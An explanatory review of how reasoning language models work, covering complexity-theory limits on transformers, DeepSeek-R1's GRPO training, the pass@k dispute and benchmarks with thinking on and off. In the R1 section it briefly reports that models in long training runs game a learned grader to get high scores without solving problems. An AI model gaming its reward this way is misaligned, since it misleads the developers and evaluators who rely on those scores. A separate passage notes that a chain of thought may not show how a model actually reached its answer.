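AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but apparently not this one. OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). That proof concerns L and its randomised version, not TC⁰.

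In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers rather than operate on bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

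OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication came closer to the subject. It also implies a lower bound on the size of ordinary Boolean circuits that check a list for repeated entries. The site Go Check Yourself verified this by computer in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). But shallow circuits of polynomial size can check for repeats by comparing every pair, so a bound for this problem can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

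One of the hundreds of new results could be a separation that has drawn little discussion, though it would be strange to overlook one. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in the field and still described separating the traditional classes as out of reach. An October paper on AI agents, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), also has to assume that route-finding in networks of one-way links lies outside TC⁰. Even a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't provide the needed separation, because the cup problem, like everything else a transformer can do in polynomially many steps, is in P. P versus NP was itself still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there were no good approaches to it.

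### From theorems to real models

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but everyday questions are short. Combining 1,000 swaps in pairs takes ten rounds, and a model with 60 layers may well have enough layers for that, so the theory doesn't rule out a large model tracking five cups through 1,000 swaps in one pass. A purely factual question needs no sequence of intermediate results. The lower bounds also don't give actual token counts, since a number of steps that grows "in proportion to n" could mean one token for every ten digits or a hundred tokens for each digit.

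The steps also don't have to be readable by humans. A model could give each of the 120 orders of the cups an arbitrary code word, such as "lamp" for B A C D E and "river" for B C A D E, and track the swaps just as well. *Ceiling of a Task* states that its results don't require a chain to be faithful or readable by humans. So even if a proof shows that a model needs its chain of thought to solve a problem, a person who reads the chain may not learn how the model solved it.

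The largest gap in the theory concerns training. The limits on a single pass hold for all possible weights, so no training method can get around them. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist. The Turing machine proof, for example, uses a transformer designed by hand, and a model trained on text and rewards may never arrive at anything similar. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses this gap with proofs about learning. Merrill and Sabharwal analysed only what transformers can express, and left to future work the question of whether reinforcement learning helps models use the power that a chain of thought gives them.

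## What training for reasoning adds to a model

The theorems don't establish what a model learns when developers reward it for right answers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had trained o1 this way but gave few details. DeepSeek published its recipe for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Nature published a revised version later that year. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the model as influential among AI researchers. Many later experiments use the same algorithm as R1.

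### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Each training step went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. The prompt told it to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate markers.
2. A program checked every answer, either by comparing a result with the known solution or by running code against test cases. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for using the markers.
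3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average answers became more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which produced more than five million answers. Nobody graded the reasoning or gave R1-Zero worked examples to imitate. DeepSeek also did not use a second neural network to do the grading, because in long training runs a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

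The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives each answer a score called its advantage. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose that two of eight answers are right, and ignore the reward for markers. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

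If only one of the eight answers is right, it scores +2.65, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as a basic limitation of the method. Another limitation is that every token in an answer gets the same score, so when a right answer includes pointless steps, training makes those steps more likely too.

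Two other terms in the algorithm keep training stable. One, called clipping, limits how far an update can move a token's probability. The other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

### Longer workings and higher scores

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

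The responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suggest that longer reasoning reaches the right answer more often, so rewarding right answers indirectly favours length, and that this may also explain why reasoning models write too much on simple problems. Some of the growth depended on the length limit, which DeepSeek doubled to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps. Response length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

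As training went on, R1-Zero checked its results and tried other approaches more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the full R1 model in several stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The next stage was fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. These combined the model's best answers with material that needed no reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

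These stages added little in mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about two points more than R1-Zero. It scored lower than R1-Zero on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) but much higher on a test of following instructions (83.3% against 46.6%).

### Learning from another model's workings

A small model can also learn to reason without rewards, through distillation, by training to predict each next token of a stronger model's written reasoning. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's output and released six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, according to the abstract of the original *DeepSeek-R1* preprint. Wen and colleagues note that DeepSeek got poor results when it applied the R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-parameter model, while distillation worked well.

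Distillation may need very little text. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions, each with step-by-step reasoning written by a Google reasoning model. The resulting model, s1, scored higher than o1-preview on competition mathematics. It seems unlikely that 1,000 examples taught the model much mathematics, so they may mainly have taught it to use what it already knew.

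### One attempt or many

Researchers are unsure whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Either would raise the model's score on a single attempt.

To tell them apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a model is right 5% of the time, its chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

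In practice p is unknown, so researchers collect n answers, count the c right ones and calculate the share of all possible selections of k answers that include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two of the eight answers above were right, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a 100-problem test. It would score about 5% with one attempt per problem, and about 96% with 64 attempts if one correct answer is enough. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so extra attempts don't raise its score. The trained model is much better for someone who asks each question once. The base model's 96% is useful only to someone who can pay for 64 answers to each question and tell which one is right.

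### Base models that overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On six collections of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva collection, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with pictures.

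Yue and colleagues also followed a model during training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while its pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, base models could also solve almost every problem that their trained versions could. They concluded that the training makes a model produce correct answers more often but doesn't enable it to solve problems that its base model can't.

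DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, by contrast, beat the Qwen model it was built from at every k. The measure can therefore detect a gain in ability, at least when a model is trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

Part of the evidence is thin, because Yue and colleagues used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, to show that the base model was already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning.

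### Lucky guesses and short training runs

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one, and a model that has understood part of the problem can guess better than that. With that many attempts, a model's score may therefore include a good deal of luck.

Yue and colleagues read workings by hand to check whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck. They looked at the GSM8K word problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one correct working for 24 of 25. For equally hard AIME problems, they found one for five of six, after leaving out an unclear case. The base models also overtook the reasoning-trained models on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

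Wen and colleagues introduced a measure, CoT-Pass@K, that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the working are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check the working of each attempt several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue's group had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 exam took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

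The evidence for the reply is weaker on other tests. There was little difference on two easier collections and no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and requires answers in forms that the training hadn't covered. Wen and colleagues name their AI judge as a main limitation. It learned from a reasoning model's workings, so it may favour workings that resemble its own.

Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rewarding only answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's workings are sound, and that sound workings lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. By the GRPO formula, sound workings get an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training makes sound workings more common. The argument holds whenever sound workings succeed more often than flawed ones, but it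 covers only the training questions. Flaws may also remain. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, nearly all answers to the easier questions were right after 180 steps, but many of the workings behind them still contained errors.

Another objection to Yue's conclusion is that the models may not have been trained for long enough. In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues argued that earlier experiments had often trained on a single subject and had stopped before the model could explore. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning after longer training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Chen and colleagues reported gains that lasted up to 1,024 attempts, including on recent programming problems. That conflicts with Yue's programming results, although the models and training differed.

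### Signs that the skill is already there

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their weights. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's workings into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each kind, they looked for numbers that would make the base model write that kind of sentence when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the answers, while signals from the reasoning model determined which numbers to add and when.

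For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model while affecting only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In the largest pair, the base model scored 61% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the combination scored 82%, and the reasoning model scored 96%. Adding random numbers of the same size made the base model worse. For four distilled models, the method recovered only 11% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones, which fits Yue's result for distillation. They acknowledge that their method may work less well on distilled models.

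The combined system still depends on the trained model for the timing and for finding the numbers to add. So the experiment suggests that the base model can carry out the individual steps, but not that it could organise them alone, and organising them may be most of the difficulty on hard problems.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used a base model without training it for reasoning. They changed how a program picks answers from the model, so that it favours whole answers to which the model gives a high probability. They raised each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. Because there are too many possible answers to list, the program starts with one, rewrites it from a random point onwards, and compares the two probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It repeats this many times.

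With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model improved from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH-500, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO. On a set of programming problems, it scored 57.3%, higher than the GRPO version's 53.7%. The method required the model to generate almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

Two details make the result less striking. Lowering the temperature alone raised the base model's score on MATH-500 to 69.0%. The trained version also wrote only 671 tokens per answer, compared with the base model's 600, so it had not learned to produce long reasoning as R1-Zero had.

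The method failed on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the 2024 AIME, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The method scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. More of its answers got stuck in repetition or ended without a result.

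### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out existing skills, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a Qwen model on mathematics with random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen itself gained little on the 2025 AIME.

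Researchers disagree about why random or wrong rewards improve this Qwen model's scores. Shao's group pointed to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits. This model tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which helps it. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test, because when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that strong models from other families also improve with random rewards.

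*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports that last claim. It describes training an OLMo-2 model on "questions" made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin tosses. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. A Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. The models can't have learned any mathematics from such data, so they must already have been able to solve those problems. Any study that credits reinforcement learning with a new skill should therefore include a comparison with random rewards, preferably on problems newer than the model.

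### The dispute in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, still calls the question "fundamental and unresolved". The later experiments show more precisely what the training changes.

Zhang and colleagues had their 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems while the trained model ran alongside. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way, which raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. The answers also became almost twice as long, because each replacement affects everything the base model writes after it.

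The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35% of the improvement from training. Making the base model write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three quarters of the tokens taken from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording. Training had therefore taught the model something more specific than a habit of pausing to check.

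With 256 attempts, the base and trained models both scored about 61%. The two combined reached 67.5%, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own score with that many attempts suggests. Zhang and colleagues say this result doesn't prove that training created reasoning the base model lacked.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model at 13 points during its training. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and measured how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier's scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model got no better at representing mistakes, though this is only one very small model.

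The best argument that training for reasoning gives a model new abilities is that making its existing skills more reliable lets it combine them to solve problems that were practically out of reach. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will probably all fail. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to make a similar argument that reinforcement learning can build long chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model.

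Standard training may rarely teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't, because a problem that the model never solves gives it no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the main reason trained models stay within the base model's range, and argues that a planned sequence of problems can extend that range. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a supporting proof that in many cases reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already produces the right kind of answer often enough.

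Short training runs on a fixed set of problems seem mostly to make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Distillation from a stronger model can add new abilities. Longer or better-planned reinforcement learning probably can too, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

### Small models and mathematics problems

Nearly all of these comparisons use models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth the size of R1-Zero. The leading American companies don't release the base models behind their commercial products, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them. The training runs are also short. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained for 460 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model past its base.

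Most of these studies use mathematics problems because programs can check the answers. The results may not carry over to work in which a model uses tools and receives new information as it goes, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that training on such work might produce new abilities. Many of the studies also rely on Qwen models, and the response of those models to random rewards shows that results from a single model family can be misleading.

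Saying that an ability is "already in the base model" is also meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. A limit of 256 or 1,024 attempts is a practical choice, and a different limit can reverse the ranking.

The training of base models is changing too. DeepSeek says that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) goes further, describing a "reasoning stage" before the base model is finished and using pass@k to measure what the model can do afterwards. If a base model has already been trained on written reasoning, its ability to reason doesn't tell us whether reinforcement learning could have produced that ability without such training.

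## The same model with thinking on and off: where reasoning helps

Researchers have also tested models with and without reasoning on a much wider range of tasks than mathematics, and the benefit of reasoning varies greatly by type of task.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the largest early comparison, appeared in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1. It collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that had tested models both with a chain of thought and with direct answers. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

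They found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues also tested where the written steps help. They had models turn each problem into a plan, such as a short computer program, and then solve it in different ways. For many models, answering directly from the plan didn't account for most of the improvement. Working through the plan step by step did better, and giving it to a program that could run it usually did better still. The written steps therefore helped mainly with doing calculations and keeping track of the results.

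All of this concerned reasoning steps produced by prompting. A model trained to reason might also improve on tasks where prompting made little difference.

### Two modes or two siblings

The cleanest way to test where reasoning helps is to run one hybrid model with thinking on and off, because its stored knowledge is the same in both modes. Researchers can also compare sibling models, which a developer trained differently from the same base, but the difference in results then reflects the training as well as the longer reasoning.

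Two problems can distort either comparison. With a closed model, customers can't check whether the company changes anything else when they switch thinking on. The model may also still reason when thinking is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that hybrid models only partly suppress their reasoning when told not to think, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) calls the result an "unstable halfway mode". If a model still works through a problem in its visible answer, the test compares long reasoning with short reasoning and understates the benefit of thinking.

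The prompt can have the opposite effect if it asks for only the answer. A non-reasoning model then can't write out the steps it normally would for a calculation, but a reasoning model still can in its hidden working, so the gap between the two will look too large.

### Accuracy gained per token

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, looked at whether the gains justify the extra tokens. They analysed 151 runs, each of one model on one benchmark, across seven benchmarks. Their Token Economy Score, or TES, divides the gain in accuracy by the multiple of tokens used:

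TES = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

Accuracy is in percentage points, and the token counts include the thinking and the answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with 1,000 tokens per question and 65% with 5,000. It gains five points for five times the tokens, so its score is 5/5 = 1. Wani and colleagues treat 1 as the break-even point and anything below 0 as wasteful or harmful.

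They acknowledge that the break-even point is only a convention. A company that loses a lot of money on each wrong answer might pay fifty times as much for five more points. The score also depends only on how many times the token count multiplies, so going from 200 to 400 tokens counts the same as going from 20,000 to 40,000, although the second increase costs a hundred times as much.

The score was highest on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam. It also averaged above 1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and on IFBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions. It was low on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Wani and colleagues conclude that the structure of a task matters more than its difficulty. Reasoning helps when each step depends on earlier ones, but helps little when the task mostly requires recalling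 knowledge.

That explanation fits the earlier results on prompted steps, but the benchmarks don't test it cleanly. This analysis counts MMLU-Pro as "knowledge recall", yet Sprague and colleagues found that the mathematics in it accounts for most of the gain from a chain of thought. A low score can also mean that the model was already doing well without reasoning and had little room to improve.

Wani and colleagues could also compare effort levels for some models. In the table, the first two scores compare each level with the non-reasoning baseline, and the last column compares the higher level with the lower one. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields.

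| Benchmark | Model and change in effort | TES at lower effort | TES at higher effort | Change in accuracy (points) | TES of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | 8.05 | 3.76 | +2.3 | 1.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | 3.27 | 0.98 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| HLE | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | 1.24 | 0.87 | +2.4 | 1.53 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | 1.07 | 0.67 | +1.3 | 0.78 |
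| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | 1.15 | 0.68 | +0.3 | 0.18 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | 0.68 | 0.23 | −1.7 | −0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | 1.33 | 0.30 | +1.5 | 0.26 |

The score against the baseline fell every time. The score of a step is the change in accuracy divided by the multiple of tokens. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.2 used nearly six times as many tokens to gain 1.5 points. Both losses in accuracy are small. The 1.7-point drop on GPQA Diamond is only three or four questions, which could easily be chance.

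In the median run with reasoning, thinking tokens made up 94.7% of the cost, and the prompt and answer made up the rest.

Some of the comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better than others. Some open-weight models ran with the same weights in both modes, but Wani and colleagues call their pairs of closed models "vendor-paired" because the two models may differ in more than reasoning. They had no non-reasoning version of Gemini, so they compared it with the best non-reasoning model from any company, which mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models. They also left out one Grok pair in which the non-reasoning version, probably stuck in a loop, wrote 870,000 tokens and the reasoning version wrote 48,000.

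All three authors work for Lenovo, which sells servers, and the paper favours running models on one's own servers. They calculate that this can cut the cost of a run by a factor of 2 to 26 if there is enough work to keep the machine busy. The Token Economy Score doesn't depend on prices, so this conflict of interest matters much less for the pattern across tasks.

### Actuarial exam questions

The gains were smaller on a set of professional questions. In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) tested models on actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Language models wrote and checked 200 multiple-choice questions, and Schmidt kept the 100 that the tested models got wrong most often. Six models had both a standard and a reasoning version.

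Reasoning raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average and multiplied the cost by about 2.5. Much of the average gain came from Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost. Most of the other models gained between one and four points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two. Because the test had only 100 questions, Schmidt puts the uncertainty in a five-point difference at about six points either way, so only the Opus gain is clearly larger than chance would explain.

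The prompt required every model to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Nearly half of the questions were calculations, and a model without thinking had nowhere to write the intermediate results. Opus might have closed part of the 13-point gap if it could have included its steps in the answer.

Schmidt also gave the models 100 open-ended calculations and asked them to show their reasoning briefly. The strongest reasoning models got about 85% right and strong non-reasoning models about 70%. This suggests that trained reasoning improves accuracy beyond what brief written reasoning achieves, but these were different models, so the gap may have other causes.

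Schmidt also advises that cheap standard models can nearly match expensive reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, but the best examples are themselves reasoning models. GPT-5 mini (98%) reasons by default, and gpt-oss-120b (97%) has no setting that turns reasoning off. Their scores are evidence that reasoning can be cheap, but little evidence of how well models do without it.

### Recalling facts

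Wani and colleagues argue that extra thinking can't reliably recover missing facts. That is plausible for facts the model never learned, but models also fail to produce facts they have stored.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and asked it to complete the passage. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, a model might know that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there.

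In one study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking. Across the study, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't give directly. It helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The true benefit could be larger, because GPT-5's reasoning couldn't be turned off completely, so it may have thought a little in the "off" condition.

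Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two Gemini 2.5 models and a Qwen3 model with thinking on and off on 2,000 factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. All three did better with thinking on, and the difference often grew when the models had up to 100 attempts at each question. Thinking didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so the models weren't improving just because they broke questions into parts.

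Some of the improvement from thinking didn't depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real thinking helped more, apparently because the model listed related facts that led it to the answer. Listing facts can also mislead the model, since its final answer was more likely to be false when those facts were false.

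These results are hard to reconcile with the low scores on MMLU-Pro unless the form of the question matters. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, and Calderon and colleagues found that models had no special difficulty with reversed questions when they could choose from a list. Multiple choice may therefore leave fewer answers that models need thinking to recall. Even when thinking helps on a factual question, it can be poor value, because a direct answer takes only a few tokens.

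### Everyday inferences

On some questions, reasoning changes which standard a model applies. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave models 200 inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In six of the patterns, textbook logic and ordinary usage disagree:

- From "you must tell the truth", standard logic derives "you must tell the truth or lie". In ordinary conversation, this sounds wrong.
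- From "you may have cake or fruit", people naturally conclude that they may have cake. In standard logic, this doesn't follow.

The best evidence comes from two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters, Think and Instruct, which share a base model. Ozeki's group asked Instruct to reason step by step, so this comparison avoids the problem with the actuarial test. The group also tested a pair of Qwen models but gives two different sizes for the thinking model.

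Both OLMo models answered every question correctly when logic and ordinary usage agreed. On inferences that are logically valid but sound wrong, Think followed ordinary usage 22.5% of the time and Instruct 42.5%. On inferences that sound right but aren't valid, Think followed usage 34.6% of the time and Instruct 47.9%. Across all the cases where logic and usage disagreed, Think followed logic about two thirds of the time and Instruct about one third. Instruct also answered "undetermined" in a fifth of these cases, which Think rarely did.

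Think's answers would do better on a logic exam, and the question didn't specify a standard, so these figures don't show that Think reasons worse. When Ozeki and colleagues told the models to go by everyday intuition, Think agreed with ordinary usage in 75% of the disputed cases and Instruct in 64%. When told to use formal logic, both followed it more than 90% of the time. The models differed mostly in which standard they used by default, and naming the standard removed much of the difference. The labels for everyday usage come from the literature in logic and linguistics, and the researchers haven't yet checked them against a large sample of people.

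### Predicting stock returns and survey answers

Reasoning has shown little benefit in predicting outcomes that the available information leaves very uncertain. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three small commercial models rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks a model ranked highest, bet against the ten it ranked lowest and held each position for five days. Each comparison changed only the reasoning effort and kept the model, prompt, information and trading rules the same.

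DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini each received price data, news, or news with company names removed. With each kind of information, each model ran at low reasoning effort and at its lowest setting, which was no reasoning for DeepSeek and GPT and "minimal" for Gemini. After trading costs, none of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain from the higher setting. The largest estimated gain was 0.06% a day, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a loss of 0.07% to a gain of 0.20%.

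Daily returns vary so much that the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Chen and Wang would consider a gain of 0.0025% a day worthwhile, but their tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.06%, and in some cases 0.19%. The GPT comparison was also weak because GPT-5.6 Luna did so little reasoning at low effort. Based on the paper's totals, it used about 90 thinking tokens to score 25 stocks, while DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning levels.

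Low-effort reasoning appeared to hurt DeepSeek in one test. The researchers ran the model three times with the masked news on 48 of the dates, and low effort reduced returns by an average of 0.09% a day compared with no reasoning. But over the whole year the same comparison had shown a small gain that could have been chance, so the loss may not hold for other dates. DeepSeek's maximum effort didn't reliably beat no reasoning either.

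*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting how individual people answered survey questions. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points and made the models 3 to 21 times slower. But it also made the spread of predicted answers more like the spread among real people, which could matter when simulating a whole population.

### Gains and losses by kind of task

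Reasoning helps most clearly in mathematics and programming, where more than one kind of study supports the finding. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared pairs of related models at several sizes, with one model in each pair trained on worked reasoning and the other on ordinary answers. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters beat a non-reasoning model with 14 billion. Reasoning also helps with difficult factual recall, at least when the model has to produce the answer itself.

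Thinking has mixed effects on instruction following, despite the high scores on IFBench. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared five sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Thinking generally helped with instructions that required counting or coordinating parts of a response. It hurt performance on nine types of instruction that required an exact form, where one stray punctuation mark counts as a failure.

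Thinking helps little on tasks that a model can do with almost no intermediate steps. On LogiQA2, a test that rewards recognising the structure of an argument, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that non-reasoning models recovered from errors in their steps more often than their thinking counterparts. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma 4 did equally well with thinking on and off on four character-level tasks that it had nearly mastered, while a Qwen model was worse at recognising palindromes with thinking on.

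Reasoning can help a model sort text into categories, but the gain depends on the task. For one large model in *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy at detecting sarcasm from 58.8% to 66.9%. Accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative rose only from 94.0% to 94.1%, though it had little room to improve.

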